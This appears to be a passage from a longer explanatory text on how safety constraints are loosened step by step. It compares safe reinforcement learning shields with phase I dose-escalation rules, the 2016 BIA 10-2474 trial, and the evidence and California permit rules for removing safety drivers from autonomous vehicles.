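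A signal based on the car's movement would cover some of these cases. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) estimates properties such as friction from recent movements and sets its safety margin from recent prediction errors. In the basic calculation, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure chance of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A loss of grip would increase the errors and widen the margin, but only after the car had begun to slide.

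### Cliffs, gaps and first trials

SafeOpt's slope limit fails if safety changes abruptly. Suppose the robot's wheels lock when it brakes from above 1.35 m/s, and the gap drops from 30 cm to 5 cm. The trials at 1.0 m/s don't reveal this, and the rule permits 1.4 m/s. More trials at 1.0 m/s would only make the prediction there more precise. A limit L high enough to allow for the drop would have prevented the mistake, but it would have made expansion very slow or impossible.

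Separate safe regions limit performance without reducing safety. Suppose vibration makes the robot unsafe between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s but not at 2.2 m/s. If L is correct, SafeOpt can never reach 2.2 m/s. To permit that speed, the rule would need a lower bound high enough to cover the whole distance, but that bound would also imply that the unsafe speeds in between are safe. The team would need independent evidence that 2.2 m/s is safe, which would give the algorithm a second starting point. The random actions in Brorholt and colleagues' method can cross such gaps, but only by taking the risk that the shield is meant to prevent.

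Even when the safe region is connected, the first trial of anything new carries some risk. Two robots can behave identically in every situation tested so far when only one of them is safe in the next, and no analysis of the existing data can tell them apart. A method can permit the next situation only by assuming that the unsafe robot is impossible or sufficiently unlikely. That assumption may come from a slope limit, a model of the dynamics or a measure of familiarity. Clinical trials that raise drug doses step by step also depend on an assumption about the next dose.

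For SafeOpt, the chance of trying an unsafe setting is at most δ plus the chance that its assumptions are wrong. The team can choose a smaller δ and take more measurements to compensate, but repeating safe trials does little to reduce the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Searching for new settings also leads the algorithm to the edge of the safe set, where an error in the Lipschitz constant L or the confidence intervals is most likely to cause harm.

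The team can limit that harm by using a foam obstacle for the first trials at each new speed and by raising the speed one step at a time, even when the rule permits four. If the gap shrank by more with each step, the team would notice in time to stop raising the speed. But it would not discover that the wheels lock until the robot first braked from above 1.35 m/s, when the gap would already be too small.

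## Dose escalation in early clinical trials

Investigators who give a new drug to people for the first time, in a phase I trial, also have to decide how fast to loosen a constraint, in this case the dose limit. They start with a dose that animal studies suggest is safe and raise it in steps, using results from the patients treated so far as evidence for the next increase.

Phase I trials of cancer drugs mostly enrol patients whose disease no longer responds to other treatments. Investigators specify in advance which side effects are dose-limiting toxicities, meaning severe enough to be a reason not to raise the dose. They then look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which the share of patients with such a toxicity matches a target, commonly 20% to 33%. They seek the highest acceptable dose because they expect both benefit and harm to increase with the dose.

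### The 3+3 rule

Cancer researchers have long relied on a simple rule called 3+3:

1. Give three patients the current dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If one does, treat three more patients at the same dose, and move up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at this dose have one, stop. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

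Let p be the true toxicity rate at the current dose and q = 1 − p. The chance of no toxicities in three patients is q³. The chance of exactly one in the first three and none in the next three is 3pq² × q³. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, therefore give the chance of moving up as

q³ + 3pq⁵

At a dose that harms 30% of patients, the trial goes on to a higher dose about 49% of the time (0.343 + 0.151 = 0.494).

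| True toxicity rate | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The 3+3 rule is a performance threshold with a very short window. After three patients without a toxicity, the 95% upper confidence bound on the toxicity rate is still 63%. Certifying that the rate is below 30% at the same confidence level would take nine patients without a toxicity.

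Even so, the rule more often picks a dose that is too low than one that is too high. Suppose five doses have toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the target is 30%. The formula gives a 22% chance of choosing the third dose, a 10% chance of choosing a higher one and a 68% chance of choosing a lower one or none. A 3+3 trial ends at the first dose that fails, so bad luck at any step stops the dose from rising further, whereas a robot that can retry a 50-episode window will eventually pass by luck.

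### Rules that aim at a target

The continual reassessment method uses a model of how toxicity rises with dose. Patel, Brock and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders*, describe a version designed for ADePT-DDR, a trial that combines radiotherapy with a drug that stops cancer cells from repairing their DNA. The model is

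p(i) = a(i)^exp(β)

Here a(i) is the investigators' initial guess at the toxicity rate of dose i, and β is a single parameter estimated from the data. The guesses for the six doses were 1%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 25% and 35%. After each group of patients, a program updates β by Bayes' rule, and the next group receives the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the 25% target. If early toxicities lower exp(β) from 1 to 0.8, the estimate for the fifth dose rises from 25% to 33% and the estimate for the fourth from 16% to 23%, so the next group gets the fourth dose. Because β affects every dose, a toxicity at a low dose also raises the estimated rates at higher doses.

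Escalation with overdose control adds a limit on the probability that a dose is too toxic. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which investigators may not use a dose if the probability that its toxicity rate is above the acceptable range is at least 25%. From the remaining doses, they choose the one whose toxicity rate is most likely to be within the range.

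Suppose the range ends at 33%, every toxicity rate was equally likely before the trial, and the investigators use data from one dose only. After three patients without a toxicity, the probability that the rate exceeds 33% is 0.67⁴, or 20%, so the investigators may still use the dose. After one toxicity in six patients, the probability is 27%, and they may no longer use the dose, although the 3+3 rule would let them increase it. This limit accounts for uncertainty, as a certificate does, but it allows a much larger chance of error, and the probability depends on the model and the starting assumptions.

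BOIN, short for Bayesian optimal interval design, compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two boundaries. With the standard boundaries for a 25% target, the dose goes up if the observed rate is at or below 19.7%, goes down if it is above 29.8%, and otherwise stays the same. Investigators can print the decisions in a table before the trial. Liao and colleagues object that BOIN ignores what happened at other doses.

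Data from an antibody trial with a target toxicity rate of 33% illustrate the differences. None of the six patients on the four lowest doses had a dose-limiting toxicity, but one of five did at the fifth dose and two of six at the sixth. The 3+3 rule selects the fifth dose, while BOIN keeps treating patients at the sixth. A model with overdose control led to a dose between the two, where Liao and colleagues' own model estimates a toxicity rate of 32%. Their model also uses only three toxicities in 17 patients to predict a rate of 85% at the seventh dose, which no patient had received.

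Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated eleven designs with a target toxicity rate of 20%. Continual reassessment, overdose control and BOIN were among the designs that gave the largest share of patients the correct dose, and they were reasonably likely to select it. A rule that treats patients in groups of five was as accurate on two of the three toxicity curves but needed more patients. Every design did much better when the toxicity rates of neighbouring doses differed widely.

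One of Patel and colleagues' simulated cases shows a drawback that can come with the extra accuracy. The six doses have toxicity rates of 3%, 6%, 9%, 12%, 25% and 40%, and the trial starts at the second dose. The first row below gives results calculated with the 3+3 formula for these doses, and the second gives the published results for continual reassessment.

| Rule | Selects too low a dose | Selects the 25% dose | Selects the 40% dose | Average patients | Patients given the 40% dose |
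|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 16 | 2 |
| Continual reassessment | 32% | 43% | 25% | 34 | 8 |

Continual reassessment finds the right dose more often, but some of the improvement comes from using twice as many patients. It also selects the overly toxic dose more often and gives it to more people. These results come from its hardest case in a set of four, in which each of the middle four of six doses was the target in turn. Its success rate across the set ranged from 43% to 78%.

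### When harm comes late

All these rules require knowing whether each patient had a toxicity, which may take months to find out. Drugs aimed at particular molecules in cancer cells often cause delayed harm. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 36 trials of such drugs in which 57% of severe toxicities came after the first treatment cycle, which is the usual observation period.

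A short period without toxicity is weak evidence that a dose is safe. Suppose a drug harms 25% of patients, and the harm is equally likely to appear at any time in the first 12 weeks. The chance that three patients all complete three weeks without toxicity is 82%, but the chance that they all complete 12 weeks without it is 42%. A rule that treated the three-week result as final would nearly always raise the dose.

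Waiting for complete results slows a trial. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, examined a pancreatic cancer trial that enrolled new patients before earlier ones had finished follow-up. It lasted 75 weeks, and they calculate that waiting for follow-up to finish each time would have extended it to 162 weeks.

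The time-to-event version of continual reassessment counts a patient in part until follow-up is complete. A patient who has had a toxicity counts in full at once. A patient without one contributes the factor

1 − w × p

to the likelihood, the probability of the data for a given toxicity rate p. The weight w rises from 0 to 1 during follow-up. In ADePT-DDR, w is 60% at 8 weeks after radiotherapy, 80% at 12 weeks and 100% at 52 weeks, and it rises in a straight line between those points. A patient at week 10 has a weight of 70%, and one at week 32 has a weight of 90%.

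If three patients complete follow-up without a toxicity, that result is 3.4 times as likely under a true toxicity rate of 25% as under a rate of 50% (0.75³/0.5³). At week eight, when the corresponding chances of a toxicity so far are 15% and 30%, having seen none in three patients is only 1.8 times as likely under the lower rate (0.85³/0.7³).

The weights are correct only if they match the share of toxicities that have appeared by each date. Patel and colleagues had little data on this and relied largely on clinicians' judgement. They first planned to wait at least 12 weeks before each dose decision, but reduced the wait to 8 weeks because the clinicians thought the trial would take too long. In their simulations, toxicities were equally likely on any of the 413 days from the start of treatment to the end of follow-up. Only about 25% of toxicities would then have appeared by week 8 after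 radiotherapy, so a weight of 60% is too high for a patient who has had no toxicity by that point. If real toxicities were spread this evenly, the trial would tend to raise the dose too soon.

Investigators may also depart from the planned wait. In the pancreatic trial, two patients had to complete at least nine weeks at one dose before anyone received the next. Yin and colleagues found that the fifth patient received the higher dose when only one patient had completed the nine weeks. The published report did not explain why.

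BE-BOIN, the design of Chen and colleagues, adds an expected number of future toxicities to those already observed:

estimated rate = (observed toxicities + p/(1 − p) × remaining follow-up) / number of patients

Here p is a preliminary estimate from patients with complete results. The remaining follow-up is the fraction of the observation period that each unfinished patient has left, added up across those patients. Suppose four of six patients have finished, one of them with a toxicity, and the other two are halfway through without one. With a 25% target, p is 0.225 and the remaining follow-up is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the estimated rate is (1 + 0.29)/6, or 21.5%. This falls between BOIN's boundaries, so the dose stays the same. Counting the two unfinished patients as safe would have given a rate of 1/6, or 16.7%, and the dose would have gone up.

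BE-BOIN also imposes minimum waits. Investigators pause enrolment at the current dose until at least 51% of the patients there have complete results, unless the observed toxicity rate is already high enough to require a lower dose. They may not raise the dose until every patient still under observation has completed at least a quarter of the observation period. In the meantime, new patients can join the trial at lower doses that have already shown some benefit and acceptable safety.

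Chen and colleagues tested the design on eight sets of toxicity and benefit rates, with 10,000 simulated trials for each. The trials had a target of 25%, an observation period of three months and two new patients a month. Half of the toxicities came in the second half of the observation period. Once a trial had selected a maximum tolerated dose, it randomly assigned 40 more patients to that dose or the one below. The table gives averages over the eight sets. Overdosed patients are those who received more than the true maximum tolerated dose.

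| Design | Correct dose selected | Patients overdosed | All patients | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOIN with partial follow-up, no extra patients at lower doses | 52.6% | 11.5 | 69 | 51 |
| BOIN with extra patients, waiting for full follow-up | 56.1% | 10.6 | 83 | 65 |
| BE-BOIN (partial follow-up and extra patients) | 55.4% | 10.3 | 79 | 50 |
| Continual reassessment with partial follow-up and extra patients | 52.0% | 14.2 | 79 | 48 |

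Waiting for full follow-up added 15 months and hardly changed the accuracy or the number of overdoses. A team can therefore act on partial results without much loss, provided it does not count patients still in follow-up as safe. But all four designs chose the wrong dose in more than 40% of trials. The simulations also assume that every relevant toxicity appears within three months, and none of the designs could respond to one that appeared later.

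Elapsed time is part of the measurement in these trials, unlike in a fixed training schedule, because a patient's result means little until any delayed reaction has had time to appear. A team training a robot has the same reason to wait if a looser constraint might slowly wear out a joint.

### BIA 10-2474

In 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, showed how dose escalation can go wrong in healthy people. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. The Portuguese company BIAL developed the drug, and a contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, compares the approved plan with what the investigators did.

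Each group had eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on a placebo. The first eight groups took a single dose:

0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg

Later groups took the drug every day for ten days:

2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg

The daily dose had doubled at each step until the last, when it rose to two and a half times the previous level. On 10 January 2016, the fifth day of the 50 mg group, one volunteer developed blurred vision and a severe headache and went to hospital that evening. The others took their sixth dose at about eight the next morning. The first volunteer fell into a coma later that morning and died on 17 January. The other five volunteers on the drug also went to hospital, four with symptoms and one as a precaution.

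The single doses had seemed to provide a margin, because volunteers had taken 100 mg without any reported neurological harm. But a drug can build up in the body. If the body clears half of it each day, the peak amount with a daily dose of 50 mg levels off at

50/(1 − 0.5) = 100 mg

If the drug's half-life is two days, daily doses of 50 mg raise the peak amount in the body to about 141 mg after the fifth dose and eventually towards 171 mg. Bird and colleagues note that 50 mg a day would be hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be at most one day. A French expert committee reported that the half-life was long and increased with dose. The clean safety record at 100 mg therefore did not cover the levels that daily doses might produce.

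Bird and colleagues make six criticisms:

1. **Choice of dose.** The approved plan gave no doses for the daily groups, and nobody published the reasons for moving from 20 to 50 mg. The expert committee questioned doses above 5 mg, because FAAH inhibition had already occurred at that level.
2. **Blood results.** Only 18 days separated the end of the 20 mg group from the start of the 50 mg group, too short a time to use the measurements of drug levels from the 20 mg group. From the 10 mg group onwards, the investigators relied on measurements from two groups earlier.
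3. **Time between volunteers.** Only in the first single-dose group did two people, one on the drug and one on a placebo, go 24 hours ahead of the rest. Everyone else took their doses ten minutes apart.
4. **Stopping rules.** The plan ruled out a higher dose only after four or more people in a group had the same kind of severe drug-related reaction, or six or more had certain other abnormalities. Only six people in each group took the drug.
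5. **Safety review.** Two volunteers on 10 mg a day had disturbed vision on two occasions each. The safety committee judged this unrelated to the drug and approved 20 mg. The rules did not require the committee to have independent members.
6. **Combined approval.** Regulators approved the single-dose and daily-dose parts together, so they did not review the single-dose results before the daily doses began. The plan lacked a clear procedure for using those results.

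The stopping rule, which required the same severe reaction in at least four of six people, would often have missed a very dangerous dose. If a dose causes that reaction in half of the people who take it, the rule would halt escalation 34% of the time, compared with 89% for a rule that stops at two reactions. For a dose that causes the reaction in 30% of people, the figures are 7% and 58%.

A stricter count alone might not have prevented the rise to 50 mg, because the committee had attributed the earlier vision problems to something other than the drug. A 24-hour gap between volunteers would not have been long enough either, because the first symptoms came on the fifth day, when the others would already have taken four doses. But the investigators could have withheld the sixth dose after the first volunteer went to hospital. How much harm that would have prevented is unknown, since five doses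 might already have been enough to make the others ill.

Such disasters are rare. RAPS (2016), an organisation for regulatory specialists, reported European Medicines Agency figures showing about 14,700 phase I trials in the European Union since 2005, with only one other severe incident. This low rate suggests that phase I trials are generally safe, but it doesn't show that lax stopping rules are safe, because those rules go untested with most drugs.

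### The European guideline

The EMA revised its guidance after the Rennes trial, and its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect in February 2018. The guideline calls for one person in each group to receive the drug first, including in trials with repeated doses, and for investigators to review that person's data before they treat the others. How long they wait depends on how the drug acts and how much is uncertain.

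Before the next group starts, investigators should review safety data and, as appropriate, drug levels and effects from the group before it. They should also recheck earlier groups for harm that appeared after the last decision. The plan must state the largest permitted increase between doses and a maximum exposure (the amount of drug that reaches the body). Single-dose groups should normally have already covered the exposure expected from repeated doses. Investigators may extend a review if new data justify it, but they need formal approval to shorten one.

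For healthy volunteers, the stopping rules should include at least these two triggers:

- one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused
- two people in the same group have severe reactions that the drug may have caused, even if the reactions affect different organs

The word "may" means that investigators no longer need to show that the drug was responsible. As exceptions, the guideline allows investigators to treat a whole group at once if they give a clear scientific reason and, in some cases, to proceed with incomplete data on drug levels.

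The 2017 revision of this guidance was still the current version in August 2026, according to EMA's page, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*. US regulators have been working to start trials sooner. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot programme to shorten the time between identifying a drug and first giving it to people. In November, the agency then published draft recommendations for early cancer trials, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026).

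Cancer researchers are also questioning whether to look for the highest tolerable dose at all. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 722 papers on trial design and describes a move towards the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. Newer drugs may work no better at higher doses. A team that loosens a shield should likewise check whether each step improves the policy, since a step with no benefit only adds risk.

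### From patients to policies

Staggered exposure works for robots too. In the earlier example, 100 robots made 2,000 deliveries a day, and a software fault raised their failure rate to 5%. If the company had updated a single robot first, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. It could have expected three failures in that time, compared with 300 across a fully updated fleet. It would need a longer trial to catch faults that develop slowly, just as the Rennes volunteers needed more than a 24-hour gap.

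The groups used in cancer trials are too small for the robot team, which accepts much less harm. If the team used the 3+3 rule with episodes in place of patients, a policy that fails 3% of the time, three times the tolerance, would pass each step 99% of the time.

Investigators can combine results from the first patient and the thirtieth because both received the same drug, but a team training a robot cannot combine results across versions of a policy that keeps learning. Harm that appears late makes this problem worse. If motor damage takes three months to detect and training continues, the results will apply to a policy the robot no longer uses. The team has to freeze the policy for the whole observation period or keep the constraint on later versions.

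Dose-finding rules also assume that a higher dose is more toxic, which can be false even for drugs. In the ADePT-DDR trial, nobody knew whether 40 mg twice a day for 20 days was more or less toxic than 80 mg twice a day for 10 days. Patel and colleagues gave each ordering a prior probability of 50%. After each group of patients, their program recalculates both probabilities and uses the more likely ordering to choose the next dose. A robotics team faces the same uncertainty when choosing between raising a robot's speed limit and letting it into a crowded lobby. The team could adapt this method, but the number of possible orderings grows from two with two options to 120 with five.

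Finally, the formulas treat patients as independent. Patients' bodies differ, so a drug that is safe for one may harm another, and each new patient adds information. But robots with the same policy share its mistakes, so the team would learn more by testing one robot in six different buildings than by testing six robots in the same corridor.

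## Removing the safety driver from autonomous vehicles

Companies that develop self-driving cars first test them on public roads with a safety driver, a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over when necessary. Removing that person is a release decision for the whole fleet, because every car runs the same software and has the same flaws. Most of the evidence for this decision comes from miles driven with a safety driver on board, but a good safety driver, like a good shield, prevents the crashes that would reveal a bad policy.

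### What California counts

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and operating autonomous vehicles. Since 2014 it has required companies with testing permits to report disengagements. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that a disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The companies' reports also give the location, driving conditions and miles covered.

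The reports omit driving in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision. They also omit cars that operate under a deployment permit, which allows use outside a testing programme, so a company's most mature operations can be missing from the statistics.

Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025. The year before, they drove 4,498,066 test miles, including 552,895 without a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

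Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group citing DMV data. Tesla has no comparable figure because it logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025. It had logged only 562 since 2016, according to CBT News.

### Why the counts compare badly

Nuro's decline in miles per disengagement could mean that its software got worse, that the company moved to harder streets, or that it told its safety drivers to be more careful. The ratio can't distinguish between these explanations, and the DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

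Each company also decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report points out. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical roads. Over 10,000 miles each, one company's drivers take over ten times and the other's take over twice, but in each case only one takeover prevents a crash. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 5,000, although the cars are equally safe.

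An annual average also mixes different versions of the software. If a car needs a takeover every 500 miles in the first half of the year and every 5,000 miles in the second half, and drives the same distance in each, its annual average is 909 miles, which isn't accurate for either version.

Publishing the counts gives companies a reason to tell their drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous and the software look safer. The companies supply the numbers themselves, and most of them, including Waymo and Cruise, have called the reports misleading, according to an earlier article in The Robot Report.

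The first-intervention bound is a valid upper limit on the crash rate if the log includes every takeover, but here it is far too high to be useful. At 646 miles per disengagement, Nuro's cars would have about 155,000 disengagements in 100 million miles, while human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes over the same distance. The disengagement count is not enough to determine how many disengagements prevented a crash. If one in 815 did, Nuro's cars would crash about as often without a safety driver as human drivers do, and if one in 80 did, they would crash ten times as often.

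California has dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies had also opposed expanding the reports. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking on faster roads and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane.

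The new count should contain fewer false alarms, but it may leave out some dangerous mistakes. Suppose a car misjudges a gap in traffic while all its hardware and software work as designed, and the driver brakes in time. The company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. This takeover matters as much to the decision about removing the driver as one caused by a broken sensor. If the count leaves out such takeovers, the first-intervention bound no longer holds for it.

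### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Engineers can estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash by replaying each one without the driver:

1. Load the recorded positions and speeds of the car and everything around it just before the takeover.
2. Let the driving software continue from there.
3. Simulate how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have reacted.
4. Record whether the car hits anything, and how hard.

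The estimated crash rate without a safety driver is the total number of real and simulated crashes divided by the miles driven. The replay estimates h, the quantity used earlier for shields, which is the share of interventions that prevented a failure.

In 2020 Waymo published results of this kind for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. Its cars had 18 real contacts with vehicles, people or objects, and the replays added 29 more. If Waymo had counted only the real contacts, it would have missed more than half of those it could expect without safety drivers.

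The result depends heavily on how the simulator models other people. A dangerous lane change will look harmless if the simulated cyclist always swerves in time, and a harmless one will look like a crash if the cyclist never reacts. The replay also has to use the software version the car was running, since a newer version may never have got into the same situation.

Even a small error rate in the simulator can matter, because most takeovers are false alarms. Suppose a company replays 1,000 takeovers, and the simulator predicts a crash in five and no crash in 995. If it is wrong about just 1% of the 995, it has missed about ten crashes, and the true total is about 15. Engineers can't check the predictions on public roads, because they would have to let the car continue towards a possible crash. They can stage some of the situations on a test track with dummies, but the staged situations may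 not resemble the cases the simulator gets wrong.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing requires companies to report every relevant system failure, regardless of the outcome their simulated replays predict.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Crashes give more direct evidence than takeovers, but serious ones are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the zero-failure formula from the certificate test, with miles in place of episodes.

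In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower rate, the number of miles they must drive without a death is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. All the test driving in California in the latest reporting year covered about 3% of it.

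Less serious events need much less driving. The rates below come from Kalra and Paddock, and the same formula gives the distances:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event, at 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

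These distances are minimums, since they assume a perfect record. To measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing that the difference is not due to chance takes about 5 billion miles.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. The human death rate they use also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Without motorcyclists, the human rate would be lower, and autonomous cars would have to drive farther to show that they match it.

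"Driving to Safety" concludes that test driving alone cannot show that autonomous vehicles cause few enough deaths and injuries before the public uses them. Test driving could show that crashes in general are rare enough, but a car that rarely has minor crashes could still cause too many deaths. The report recommends developing other kinds of evidence, along with regulations that can change as the technology develops.

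### Adding engineering evidence to the miles

The RAND calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. But engineers have run simulations, tested components and analysed the design before the car reaches a public road. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine this earlier evidence with the driving record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers says this is more realistic than the RAND approach because nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions.

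Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the test. Experts can rarely justify that much detail. The conservative method requires only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most ε". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

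Let p be the rate that the car must beat and θ the engineers' initial confidence that its rate is no higher than ε, which is lower than p. In the worst case, a safe car has a rate of exactly ε and an unsafe one has a rate barely above p. Those are the two kinds of car that a clean record does least to tell apart. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

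θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then:

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A company needs far fewer miles than in the RAND calculation if its engineering evidence is strong, and more if it is weak. Its main task is then to justify θ, the initial confidence. Even a modest disagreement about θ matters, since an expert who is 80% confident needs more than twice as many miles as one who is 90% confident. According to the mailing-list message, strong claims are still hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

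A short test provides almost no evidence for a claim about deaths. If confidence in the claim starts at 90%, it rises to 90.004% after 50,000 miles without a death and to 90.1% after 1 million.

A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Under the most pessimistic prior, every safe car has a death rate of exactly zero, so the death rules out all of them. To continue, the analyst has to assume a minimum death rate for even the safest possible car, and defend that number as well.

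### Limited early operation

A company can put a few cars on the road before it knows the death rate over billions of miles. It can estimate how likely a fatal crash is in the next stage of operation, and expand only if that stage goes well. Bishop, Strigini and their colleague Andrey Povyakalo proposed this approach, which they call bootstrapping confidence.

In a simple version, engineers are 90% confident that the design has no flaw that could cause a fatal crash. If it does have one, they have no idea how often the crash would happen. Suppose the fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash and will now drive m more. If a flawed car crashes at a rate x per mile, the chance of a fatal crash in the next stage is

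0.1 × (e^(−xn) − e^(−x(n + m))) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−xn))

A very high x makes this chance small, because a car that dangerous would probably have crashed already. A very low x also makes it small, because the car will probably not crash in the next stage either. The worst case lies in between, and its risk depends only on the ratio of m to n:

- If the fleet next drives as many miles as it has driven so far, the chance of a fatal crash is at most 2.6%.
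- If it next drives a tenth as many, the chance is at most 0.4%.

These limits are the same for a fleet with 10,000 clean miles and one with 10 million, so the company can increase its mileage in proportion to its record. The total risk across all stages can't exceed 10%, the initial chance that the design has a fatal flaw.

The first miles are the hardest, because with no record the limit is the full 10%. A safety driver can protect people while the company builds up its first clean miles, but the company then has to count every takeover that prevented a fatal crash. The limits also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. According to the mailing-list message, the researchers have since extended their reasoning to allow for changes in the car or its use.

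### California's permit stages

The rules California adopted in April 2026 also move companies from limited to wider operation, but in stages measured in miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the order: testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, then commercial deployment. The table combines the testing rules with the deployment rules from California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Heavy vehicles are those of 10,001 pounds or more.

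| Permission | Ordinary cars | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | No minimum on public roads | No minimum on public roads |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment without a driver | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver |
| Extending driverless tests to new conditions | 25,000 miles with a safety driver | 250,000 miles with a safety driver |

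The law firm Covington calculates in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that an ordinary car must complete a total of at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment. It puts the total for heavy vehicles at 1 million, including 200,000 in California.

Before the first stage, the company must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that they are safe there. A company that already tests without drivers has to apply again before it moves to a new area or type of road, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. This rule resembles the algorithms that expand a safe set piece by piece, except that the required mileage is always the same, whether the company extends its service area slightly or moves to a different city.

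The company must also submit a year of data on system failures, crashes and hard braking. It must describe its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case covers the design, testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the company's response to incidents. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information.

The rules don't require the company to show that its failure rate is below a specified limit. The safety case must rule out "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the rules don't define the term. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV also kept self-certification, so the manufacturer itself certifies that its cars can operate without a driver.

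Waymo has published its guidelines for deciding when its vehicles can operate without a safety driver. Its reviewers assess each new software release, and predicted collision risk is one of several criteria. Assessing each release avoids one weakness of a mileage total, which can include miles driven by software since replaced. But an outsider can't treat the approval as a certificate without knowing the maximum predicted risk allowed, the chance of error and the accuracy of the prediction.

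The criteria in this section fall into the following groups:

| Criterion | Type of rule |
|---|---|
| California's mileage minimums | Time, measured in miles |
| A target for miles per disengagement | Performance threshold |
| Waymo's review of predicted collision risk | Performance threshold combined with judgement |
| RAND's miles without a failure | Certificate, if the software is frozen and the test fixed in advance |
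| Conservative Bayesian inference | Certificate that also depends on the initial confidence |
| California's safety case | Judgement, which can draw on any of the above |

### Whether a mileage minimum is evidence

California's 50,000-mile minimum does not require the miles to be free of failures, and a failure does not restart the count, so a car that needs a takeover every mile can still reach it. The total measures exposure, like the number of training steps in a fixed schedule, and reaching it is not evidence that the car is safe.

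The test miles produce evidence, because the company has to report failures and crashes. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, so a bad record can stop the release. But this depends on the officials' judgement, since the testing rules don't set a number of failures that leads to refusal.

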